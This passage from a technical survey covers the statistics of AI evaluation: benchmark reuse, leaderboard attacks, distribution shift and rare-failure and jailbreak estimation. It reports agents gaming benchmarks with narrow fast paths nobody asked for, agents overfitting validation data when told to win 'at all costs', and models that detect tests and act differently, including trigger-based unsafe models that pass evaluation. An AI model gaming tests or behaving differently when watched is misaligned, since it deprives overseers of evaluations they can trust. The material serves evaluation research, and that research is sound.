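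For 400 lists fixed in advance, the union bound limits the error to 2.2 points at 95% confidence. The combined list can exceed that limit, with an error of 6.3 points, because it depends on the scores and could not have been fixed in advance. Combining k lists on n questions gives an error of roughly 0.32·√(k/n) when k is well below n, whereas the error for fixed lists grows only with √(ln k). Combining 10,000 lists would give a reported score of about 79%.

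The attack comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), although their version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. This loses half of the information and gives about 54.5% in the same example. They ran the attack on a simulated contest modelled on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with 4,000 questions counting towards the public ranking and 8,000 held back. The attack strongly inflated the public score, while the score on the held-back questions stayed close to 50%.

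Nobody would submit random answers in earnest, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attack resembles developers' common practice of combining whichever of their models happened to score well.

### Counting the possible feedback

We can still get a guarantee by counting the possible *transcripts*, or complete records of feedback, that the developer might see. Suppose the developer follows a plan that determines each submission from the feedback so far. (If the plan involves random choices, we can imagine the developer making them all in advance.) Each transcript then leads to one final model, so m possible transcripts lead to at most m possible final models. The plan fixes all of these models before the evaluator draws any prompts, so the union bound gives the usual margin for m fixed models, √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n).

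An exact score on 10,000 prompts has 10,001 possible values, so 400 scores have about 10^1600 possible transcripts and the margin is ±43 points. The majority vote uses only whether each list scored above or below half. With that one bit per submission, there are 2^400 possible transcripts and the margin falls to ±11.9 points. The attack achieves 6.3 points, so the bound is less than twice what a developer can achieve with that information.

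Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reveals less about each submission. The evaluator picks a step size, say 4 points, and keeps track of the lowest error rate reported so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than the step, the evaluator reports the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old rate, so the developer doesn't learn how close the attempt came.

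With steps of 4 points, the reported error rate has only 26 possible values and can only fall. A transcript is determined by which submissions set a new record and what the evaluator reported each time. For 400 submissions, this leaves about 10^40 possible transcripts instead of 10^1600. The table gives the resulting margins for 10,000 prompts at 95% confidence. The Ladder's margin includes the 4-point step and applies to the best error rate so far, since the evaluator reports nothing else.

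| Feedback to the developer | 400 submissions | A million submissions |
|---|---|---|
| None until all the models are fixed | ±2.2 points | ±3.0 points |
| Ladder with steps of 4 points | ±11 points | ±16 points |
| One bit after every submission | ±12 points | ±589 points |
| Exact score after every submission | ±43 points | ±2,100 points |

Smaller steps would make the reports more precise but allow more records, and so more possible transcripts. The best step size gives an error of order (log k/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below order √(log k/n), even when the models are fixed in advance.

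The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes eight times as many prompts, compared with four times as many for a fixed model. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of one point requires about a million examples, and suggests that a competition with that many might do better to give them to the participants for training. It also points out that a participant who opens a new account for every submission gets a fresh record each time, so the majority vote works again. The same would presumably happen if several teams at one company each had their own Ladder and shared the results.

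A randomised version of the Ladder does somewhat better. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error on n prompts from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), so halving it takes between five and six times as many prompts. In the paper's experiments, a modified majority vote fooled the ordinary Ladder, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or 3 percentage points on 10,000 prompts, mostly stopped it.

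### Accurate answers to every question

The Ladder avoids much of the difficulty by estimating only how well the best model so far performs. If a developer wants an accurate score for every submission, including the failures, reporting exact scores can require a number of prompts proportional to k, because the majority vote produces an error of order √(k/n).

Adding random noise to every score reduces the number of prompts needed, n, to order √k. Any single prompt changes a score by at most 1/n, but a developer who asks k questions can pool the noisy answers, which makes one prompt's influence about √k times easier to detect. Noise with a standard deviation of order √k/n is therefore enough to hide that influence. (This is the idea behind *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics without exposing any individual.) If no submission can depend much on any one prompt, the developer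 can't fit the sample much more closely than the population. At a fixed accuracy, the noise must stay below some constant, so n has to grow in proportion to √k.

In general, no method can make the number of prompts needed for k adaptive questions grow more slowly than √k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this rate is both achievable and the best possible, by combining a 2015 lower bound by Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman with a carefully chosen noise distribution. Up to a constant factor, a million adaptive questions need 1,000 times as many prompts as a single question.

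### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Researchers have used ImageNet in tens of thousands of papers, and many tuned their models on the same 50,000 validation images. If they behaved like the majority-vote attacker, the scores would have become meaningless years ago.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reports that the error of well-known models was higher on the new images by as much as 10–15%. The cause is probably a slight difference between the new and old images rather than overfitting, because models that predated ImageNet, and so could not have adapted to it, lost about as much. Mania and colleagues add that models with better scores on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, even though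 the later models had had more time to adapt to the old sets.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final results of over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. They didn't have to recreate a dataset because the organisers had set aside a second test set from the start. Blum and Hardt had found the same in one competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Replacing its exact scores with their Ladder hardly changed the ranking. They suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using a Ladder anyway, since they ignore small differences and build only on clear improvements.

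Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models are very similar. Across 66 ImageNet models, a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. As with neighbouring severity thresholds, similar models have similar sampling errors, so the union bound is wider than necessary. With 50,000 images and models that are 75.6% accurate, about 257,000 models can be tested to within one percentage point under the ordinary union bound, and about four times as many when similarity is taken into account.

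A factor of four makes little difference when only the logarithm of the number matters. It also applies to models fixed in advance, whereas the version for adaptive reuse requires a small set of representatives for all the models that any transcript could have led to. It is unclear how anyone would check that such a set exists.

Models with many possible answers are also harder to attack. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) shows that the largest possible bias shrinks as the number of answer options m grows, roughly as √(k/(mn)) until a term of order k/n dominates. A random guess among 1,000 categories is rarely right, so its score reveals little about the answer key.

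### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation is closer to the transcript count. A modern image network has millions of weights, but a researcher can reproduce one from a page or so of instructions, because random starting values and the training data determine the rest. A short description limits the number of possible models, as it does for compressed networks, so the union bound holds however the developer arrived at the model.

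The description must not rely on anything people learned from the test set. Arora and Zhang therefore imagine a referee who knows everything in the field up to the day the test set was created, and nothing after it. The referee understands "train with momentum 0.9", since momentum is an old technique, but would need a full explanation of "use batch normalization", because that method might have become popular for doing well on these test images.

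They wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet networks. For ResNet-152, whose top five guesses miss the right category on 4.49% of the validation images, the description took between 426 and 1,032 bits. The resulting upper bounds on the true error rate ranged from 7.4% to 9.5%. For DenseNet-264, which had an observed error of 5.29%, the bounds ranged from 8.1% to 10.4%.

These bounds are informative, which is remarkable for networks of this size. Much of the spread comes from choices about what to count. The shortest descriptions assume that the design of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, was not influenced by the test set, and they count each character of English as one bit. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but nobody can test what the referee would understand, because the referee is imaginary.

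Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran the experiment with AI agents, which can start without any memory of earlier work. One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program and saw its score on a validation set. Another agent summarised the explorer's strategy in a short prompt. A third, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and had to build a model as good as the explorer's. All three were instances of Claude Opus.

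The experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, images, language modelling and a reward model for training chatbots. With prompts of at most 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. In a separate language-modelling example with about 30 non-default settings, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed at eight. An empty prompt recovered only the result of the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

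The formal guarantee for these prompts is weak. If we allow any string of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin on 5,000 validation examples is ±19 points. The guarantee also covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Their similar performance is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the explorer's model.

Restricting what the explorer sees gives a much tighter bound. In a second set of runs, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the previous best. They set a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible transcripts by the jth improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is ±2.4 points for the first improvement and ±4.7 points for the seventh, which has about 14 million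 possible transcripts. Giving the explorer exact scores over the same 50 submissions would produce a margin of more than ±20 points.

On all eight datasets, the explorer that received only one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as the one that received full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

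Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting to check that short prompts would also expose it. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. At all 38 of these points, reproducers working from 128-token prompts failed to match the inflated result. They also failed to match the validation result at 6 of the other 64.

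This was a very obvious kind of cheating, and the test may miss subtler kinds. The test also depends on the agents' underlying model not having memorised the validation data during training, which would let information bypass the prompt. Bertran and colleagues argue against memorisation because improvement was slow over many attempts and very short prompts failed, but they concede that only newly collected data would settle the question.

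### Many ways to be the best

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with a single score. Language model evaluations usually report several scores, such as accuracy on different tasks, refusals and cost, and users weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi study what happens to the Ladder when a model can be the best under any of these weightings.

If models have a single score and each record must beat the last by a minimum margin, only a limited number of records is possible. With several scores, a model that sets no record on the overall average may still be best for someone who cares mostly about mathematics. Take three models whose error rates on two tasks are (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). The second beats the first by 10 points if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both by at least 30 points if only the second task counts. Allouah and Duchi define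 the *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest sequence in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by at least a fixed margin under some permitted weighting.

If each user looks at only one of d tasks, the capacity grows in proportion to d, because every task has its own short series of records. If users may choose any weighting of the tasks, the capacity grows exponentially with d. This is because the models' error rates can lie on a bowl-shaped surface where each point has the lowest weighted error under some weighting. Each extra task adds a dimension, which multiplies the number of well-separated points that fit on the surface.

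On the order of log k criteria are enough for each of k submissions to be the best under some weighting. A developer can then encode any question about the hidden prompts as a tiny change in the next submission's error rates. Since that submission is certain to win, the leaderboard must report its score, which reveals the answer. The number of prompts needed therefore rises from order log k, for any fixed number of criteria, to the √k required for general adaptive questions. Reporting only the winner's identity doesn't prevent this, because the developer can find a score by binary search, comparing each submission with another of known quality.

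Allouah and Duchi's mechanism, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new set of scores only if it improves on the earlier ones by a margin under some weighting, and adds noise to what it publishes. It needs few prompts when the frontier capacity is small. But the theory doesn't specify its constants, so an evaluator can't use it to work out whether five criteria are already too many.

They also tried an attack on recorded results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. The attacker picks two existing models that fail on different prompts and builds thousands of *routers*, which randomly assign each prompt to one of the two models. The attacker submits all the routers, then combines those that did well into a final router by majority vote.

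In one version, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. The table compares the two versions over 250 trials, with 2,048 routers for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. The gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the best published error rate and the best on held-out prompts. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused prompts but not on the held-out ones.

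| Benchmark | Gap, task scores | Gap, overall records | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

No final router came first on the held-out prompts in any trial. Task scores leak more information because many routers are unbeaten on some combination of tasks. By contrast, in a random series of 32,768 different overall scores, only about 11 on average exceed all earlier scores. Even so, these records alone produced a false winner in more than half of the trials on three of the four benchmarks. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% with overall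 records, but only to 66.8% with task scores.

The routers also bypass the protection that Feldman and Hardt found in questions with many possible answers. When exactly one of the two models is right, the attacker chooses between only two options, however many answers the question allows.

Only a determined developer would submit 32,768 routers to a public leaderboard, but an automated search could easily test that many on a company's own copy of a benchmark. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes near this worst case. Their results weaken the argument that developers are safe if they respond only to clear improvements, because having several criteria gives them many more clear improvements to respond to.

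### Agents that improve themselves

An agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools or code, and keeps the changes that raise its score, reuses a benchmark far faster than a research community does. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies transcript counting to such agents. In each round, the agent proposes K changes to the current system, and the paper's method, REUSE, returns only which change to adopt, if any.

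If the agent has adopted p changes before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) possible sets of rounds in which it adopted them and K^p possible sequences of winning candidates. REUSE divides a total error allowance, say 5%, among all these histories and the K candidates that follow each history. With eight candidates per round, each candidate's allowance is 0.16% in the first round. By round 50, after three adopted changes, it is about 1.3 × 10^(−14).

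REUSE compares the new system with the current one only on prompts where one passes and the other fails. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to win on any of these prompts. Half of the allowance goes to this test and half to estimating the size of the improvement. A new system that loses on none of these prompts needs at least 11 wins in the first round and 48 in the round-50 example.

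Sun and colleagues tested this on an agent that adjusted a program for classifying forest cover from map data. They ran each method 30 times, for 200 rounds each time. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a search that kept the best-scoring candidate adopted 13 changes per run, about 19% of which made no real improvement when judged on 50,000 held-out examples. REUSE adopted 3.2 changes per run, all of them improvements. A standard correction that divides the allowance equally among all 1,600 comparisons also made no false adoptions, but it adopted only 1.3 changes per run and improved accuracy by only 2.4 points.

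The final systems, however, improved by almost the same amount, with accuracy rising 7.02 points under REUSE and 7.04 under the unguarded search. The unguarded search's score on the reused examples overstated its improvement by only about 0.4 points. The useless changes did little damage, much as in the studies of human researchers. REUSE adds a guarantee for each adopted change, which matters if people rely on the record of improvements. So far the evidence comes from one fairly simple task.

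Selection can distort results more when a program can detect what the benchmark measures. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, write fast programs for graphics processors. After each attempt, the models received detailed results for a few settings, such as particular input sizes. Of the 53 programs that clearly beat the starting version on those settings, 16 did not clearly beat it on a setting held back until the end.

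Nobody had asked the models to game the benchmark. In one case, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, the only value of that parameter the benchmark measured. The program ran eight times faster than the original when d was 2, but 10% slower when d was 3. Two of the 16 programs gave wrong answers on the untested setting. Two others showed no speed-up there for a harmless reason, which was that the hardware was already at its limit.

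The final setting was deliberately different from the measured ones, not a random draw from the same source, so these failures are not purely statistical. A sample of a few settings would have revealed little about others anyway. But the failures show agents finding narrow solutions without being told to, and a transcript count can't rule out such solutions when the feedback is detailed and very few settings are measured.

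### Training on the evaluator's prompts

Developers sometimes get the prompts themselves. A red team that finds *jailbreaks*, requests that get past a model's safeguards, usually passes them on to the developer, who may then train the model to refuse them. Counting feedback doesn't help here, because the new model can depend on everything in the prompt set. If it passes the same prompts on a second run, it may have learned to refuse jailbreaks more generally or only those in the set.

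*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models repeated testing as a contest between an evaluator and a trainer. In each round, the evaluator derives new prompts from old ones, for instance by paraphrasing, and the trainer trains the model on those prompts and its own variations of them. Training on a prompt fixes the model's behaviour on that prompt and on every other prompt within some distance ε of it. The evaluator succeeds as long as it can find prompts outside these regions.

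In the simplest case, the prompts lie on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator tries p equally spaced prompts one after another, and the trainer can shift a known prompt around the circle by multiples of 1/q. The outcome depends on whether ε is greater than gcd(p, q)/(pq), where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With p = 5 and q = 3, this threshold is 1/15. For example, a shift of 1/3 lands 1/15 away from the evaluator's prompt at 2/5. If ε is below 1/15, the trainer's variations miss and the evaluator finds a failure in all five rounds, but if ε is slightly above it, the trainer can cover the whole set in three rounds.

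Real prompts don't lie on a circle, so it is more useful to ask whether training affects only nearby prompts. Wang and colleagues trained three small open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then tested them on 2,999 others, with ten replies to each. In all three families, how often the trained model refused a prompt depended strongly on how close it was to the nearest training prompt, measured in the model's internal representations. The models' general ability hardly changed and they still answered nearly all harmless requests, so the training had not simply broken them or made them refuse everything.

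A large developer would train on far more than 47 prompts and adjust the model more extensively, which might spread the effect further, though the experiments don't show how far. An evaluator who has handed over the prompts should therefore assume that the fix may be local until a new sample shows otherwise. If 200 of 10,000 sampled prompts fail, and training on those 200 fixes only them and a few close variants, the model will pass all 10,000 on a second run but still fail nearly 2% of a new sample from the same distribution. Hoeffding's margin of ±1.4 points applies again to the new sample because the developer finished the model before the evaluator drew that sample.

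## When deployed prompts are different or far more numerous

An evaluation bounds the failure rate only for the distribution its prompts came from. After release, users may send a different mix of prompts, and they will almost certainly send more than anyone tested. We can still use a test result to bound the failure rate in deployment if we know how much the two distributions differ.

Write Q(x) for the probability of a prompt x in testing and P(x) for its probability in deployment. The *density ratio* P(x)/Q(x) is how many times likelier the prompt is in deployment. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

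deployment failure rate = sum of Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over all failing prompts

If no prompt is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the testing failure rate. After 1,000 test prompts with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the testing failure rate, so the limit in deployment is 3% for B = 10 and 30% for B = 100. Lowering the deployment limit to 0.3% at B = 100 takes about 100,000 test prompts with no failures.

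The bound is exact when every failing prompt has a ratio of B. But B is infinite if deployment includes even one prompt that testing could never produce. An evaluator can set such prompts aside and assume they all fail, which adds at most their share of deployment to the failure rate.

A single prompt with a very high ratio determines B, however rarely it occurs. The *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) instead measures how much the ratio varies over test prompts:

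χ² = sum of Q(x) × (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² over all prompts

The ratio averages 1 in testing, so χ² is its variance. The difference between the two failure rates is the covariance, in testing, between the ratio and failure. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so if f is the failure rate in testing,

deployment failure rate ≤ f + √(χ² × f(1 − f))

Suppose one topic makes up 0.1% of test prompts and 10% of deployed ones, and nothing else changes. Then B is 100 and χ² is about 9.8. With f = 0.3%, the first bound gives 30% and the second 17.4%. The true worst case is 10.2%, which occurs when the model fails on the whole topic and on a few prompts outside it.

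Testing the topic separately would give a much better bound. If the model passes 1,000 prompts on the topic and 1,000 on everything else, we can be 95% confident that both failure rates are below 0.37%. The deployment failure rate is then also below 0.37%, whatever share of deployed prompts is on the topic.

### Comparing prompts without running the model

For natural language, nobody knows the density ratio of individual prompts. But if the set of prompts on which the model fails belongs to some class of sets, the deployment failure rate is at most the test failure rate plus the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set in that class. An evaluator can estimate that difference from prompts alone, without running the model or judging replies.

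The number of prompts needed again depends on the VC dimension, because the estimate must hold for every candidate set at once. Estimation is easy for a small class. For example, if the model fails exactly on prompts above some severity threshold, then by Massart's inequality 10,000 prompts from each distribution are enough to estimate the largest difference to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

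*A theory of learning from different domains*, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), gives the standard bound of this kind. It is for classifiers, so it compares P and Q on the sets where two classifiers in the class disagree. It also adds the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in the class achieves. If no classifier in the class does well on both, the bound is useless.

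Large networks also make the estimated difference between test and deployment prompts useless. A class that shatters the sampled prompts can separate the test sample from the deployment sample perfectly, so the estimate is 100 points even if both samples came from the same distribution.

### Testing for many environments at once

A developer may want guarantees for many deployments, say one for each country or customer. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) call each prompt distribution an *environment* and ask how many tests it takes to estimate a fixed model's failure rate to within ε in all m environments.

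If the m environments are unrelated, estimating the failure rate in each one takes on the order of m/ε² tests. In the proof, each environment has a single prompt of its own. The model's replies are random, and a coin flip for each prompt decides whether its failure probability is 2ε above or below 50%. Tests on one prompt give no information about the others, and determining the result of each coin flip takes on the order of 1/ε² tests. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because any environment could be the worst.

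With 100 environments, a margin of ±5 points and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound and the union bound require about 1,660 prompts per environment, or 166,000 in total.

Overlapping environments can share prompts. Wu and colleagues' method uses *importance weighting*:

1. Draw all the test prompts from a single distribution Q, and run the model on each one once.
2. For each environment P, score every failure as P(x)/Q(x) and every pass as 0. By the same identity as before, the average score in the long run is the failure rate in P.
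3. Split the scores into blocks, average each block, and report the median of these averages.

Taking the median prevents a few failures with very large ratios from distorting the estimate, as they could with an ordinary average. The mean squared score is at most 1 + χ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of 8(1 + χ²)/ε² scores is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median can be off by that much only if at least half of the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

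The evaluator chooses Q to make the largest χ² over all the environments as small as possible. This smallest value, V, is the *chi-squared radius* of the environments, and the number of tests needed is on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

The model's capacity doesn't appear, because the model was fixed before the draw.

Suppose each of the 100 environments draws prompts uniformly from its own half of a common pool. If we sample from the whole pool, every ratio is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. Since the scores lie between 0 and 2, Hoeffding's bound applies to their ordinary average, and about 6,600 prompts are enough for all 100 environments. The median-based method doesn't assume a limit on the ratios, and it would need about 122,000 prompts with the constants in its proof. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required number of prompts grows than for planning a test.

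An equal mixture of the environments gives ratios of at most m, so V is always less than m. When environments don't overlap at all, V is m − 1, and sharing prompts saves nothing. Wu and colleagues also prove that the log m factor is sometimes unavoidable, even when V is at most 1.

When there are infinitely many environments, they choose a finite set such that every environment is within ε/2 of some member in total variation distance. In their example, a prompt is a list of k yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same unknown probability. Covering every possible value of that probability takes on the order of √k × log(k/(εδ))/ε² tests.

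Under their lower bound, an evaluator who draws independent prompts from one distribution needs on the order of V/ε² tests. The bound requires that no environment puts much more probability than Q on prompts that Q almost never produces. Some condition like this seems necessary. Suppose an environment differs noticeably from Q only on a set of prompts that has probability 0.1% in the environment and one in a billion under Q. Then χ² is about 1,000, but these prompts can change the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an evaluator can safely ignore them. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a different measure of overlap would remove the need for this condition.

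The method also requires the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each sampled prompt. An evaluator could calculate this ratio if the environments differed only in their shares of known categories, such as languages or topics. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the environments and leave partial knowledge to future work. Their guarantees apply to average failure rates, and they prove that no similar guarantee is possible in general for correctness on every prompt.

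### Failures that are rare in testing and common in deployment

If the evaluator knows nothing about deployment, a model can do well in testing and badly afterwards. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested almost entirely in dry weather. An owner in a snowy region then uses it in snow on nearly every trip.

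Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain *trigger* prompts. The paper uses ε and δ in a different sense from the rest of the theory above:

- ε is the highest probability that a test prompt is a trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that a deployed prompt is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates on trigger prompts and on other prompts.
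- m is the number of test prompts.

For any method of estimating the deployment failure rate from the test results, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the probability that none of the m test prompts contains a trigger, in which case both models give the same results. Their deployment failure rates differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

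Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts and 20% of deployed ones, and the unsafe model fails on every trigger and on nothing else. With 1,000 test prompts, the bound is 4.5 percentage points. The proof could give 9 points by directly using the fact that the errors for the two models must add up to at least δL when their results are identical. An evaluator who reports a failure rate of zero after a test with no failures would be wrong by 20 points if the model is the unsafe one.

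More test prompts eventually solve this problem, but only if the testing method can produce a trigger. The evaluator then needs 10,000 prompts on average to hit the first trigger, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

An evaluator who chooses each prompt based on earlier replies might find triggers sooner. Srivastava's bound for such evaluators is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), which is only about 0.002 percentage points in the same example. The proof assumes that triggers are placed at random, so every prompt has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it. But deployed prompts then have the same chance on average, and the gap between testing and deployment disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such an evaluator would miss a 20% failure rate. To keep a large gap, Srivastava must assume that the deployment environment contains a cryptographic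 secret that the evaluator lacks.

Srivastava also considers an evaluator with a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags triggers. The result assumes that each prompt either is a trigger or isn't, that the evaluator knows how often the probe misses triggers and how often it wrongly flags other prompts, and that the evaluator has a sample of deployed prompts. For a probe that catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other prompts, the stated formula requires about 61,700 deployed prompts for a margin of ±5 points at 95% confidence. The evaluator could instead run the model on 738 deployed prompts and get the same guarantee from Hoeffding's bound.

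The proof's formula for the failure rate on trigger prompts is also wrong. It gives twice the true value when the probe never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the triggers.

A model that recognises tests can create the same kind of gap, because any sign that the test is over can act as a trigger. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the report gives little information about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

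Santos-Grueiro proves that two models that react to signs of being tested can be equivalent under an evaluation and still diverge in deployment. The paper also proves that a single model's pass rates in testing and deployment can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the input always reveals whether the model is in a test, the bound allows any difference.

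### More requests than tests

Even if deployed prompts follow the test distribution exactly, there may be a million times as many of them. If each of k independent requests fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A clean run of 1,000 prompts can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, there is an even chance of at least one failure in 230 requests and a 95% chance in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the next k requests is at most 5%, a developer must show that the failure rate is below about 0.051/k. This takes about 58 clean tests for every future request, or 58 million tests for a million requests.

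*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those in deployment. This helps when deployed prompts differ from evaluation prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution when failures are rare enough.

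### Many tries at the same request

Someone who wants a harmful reply may send the same request repeatedly. If the model complies on 1% of tries, there is a 63% chance that it complies at least once in 100 independent tries.

The same average failure rate of 1% can produce very different results when each request is tried 100 times. If every request fails on 1% of tries, about 63% of requests will fail at least once. If 1% of requests always fail and the others never do, the figure stays at 1%. Evaluators therefore need to know how failure probabilities vary between requests, which they can't learn from one reply per request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports experiments in which estimated failure rates were near zero with very few replies per prompt and settled only after a moderate number.

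Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that the safest requests determine the long-run behaviour. The share of requests that have not failed after k tries falls roughly as

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

for constants C, ν and μ. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the share falls only as a power of k. If even the safest request fails on 1% of tries, the share falls at least as fast as 0.99^k, leaving fewer than one request in 20,000 after 1,000 tries. In their experiments, the decline followed a power law when there was no attack. Under attack, it became exponential for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, but stayed close to a power law for the stronger GPT-Turbo 4.5.

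Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern for prediction. They assume that failure probabilities across requests follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over such a distribution gives a power law for large N. An evaluator who has made n tries per request can then predict the result of N tries:

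share with no failure after N tries ≈ share with no failure after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the Beta distribution to the numbers of failures. For example, if 40% of requests have not failed after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 16% will still not have failed after 1,000 tries.

They tested the power-law formula on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the share that would fail within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed failure rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts too few failures because it gives a request with no failures in 100 tries no chance of ever failing. In one case, 92.6% of requests failed within 1,000 tries, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the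 formula predicted 89.4%.

Comparisons between attacks also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

These predictions extend only ten times beyond the data, and the largest average error in any of the twelve combinations was about 6 points. Feng and colleagues say that the fit applies only to the set of requests that produced it. A longer extrapolation would depend more on the Beta distribution, under which every request eventually fails. If some requests never fail, the formula will overestimate the risk after enough tries.

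Trying a prompt repeatedly also makes it more likely that a judge will wrongly flag at least one reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of a set of unchanged requests. A keyword-based judge found at least one failure for every request, whereas a judge based on the language model Qwen3 found one for only half.

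### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures among many new prompts from a small test in which none appeared. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

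1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every prompt is nearly safe. With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, it is 63%.

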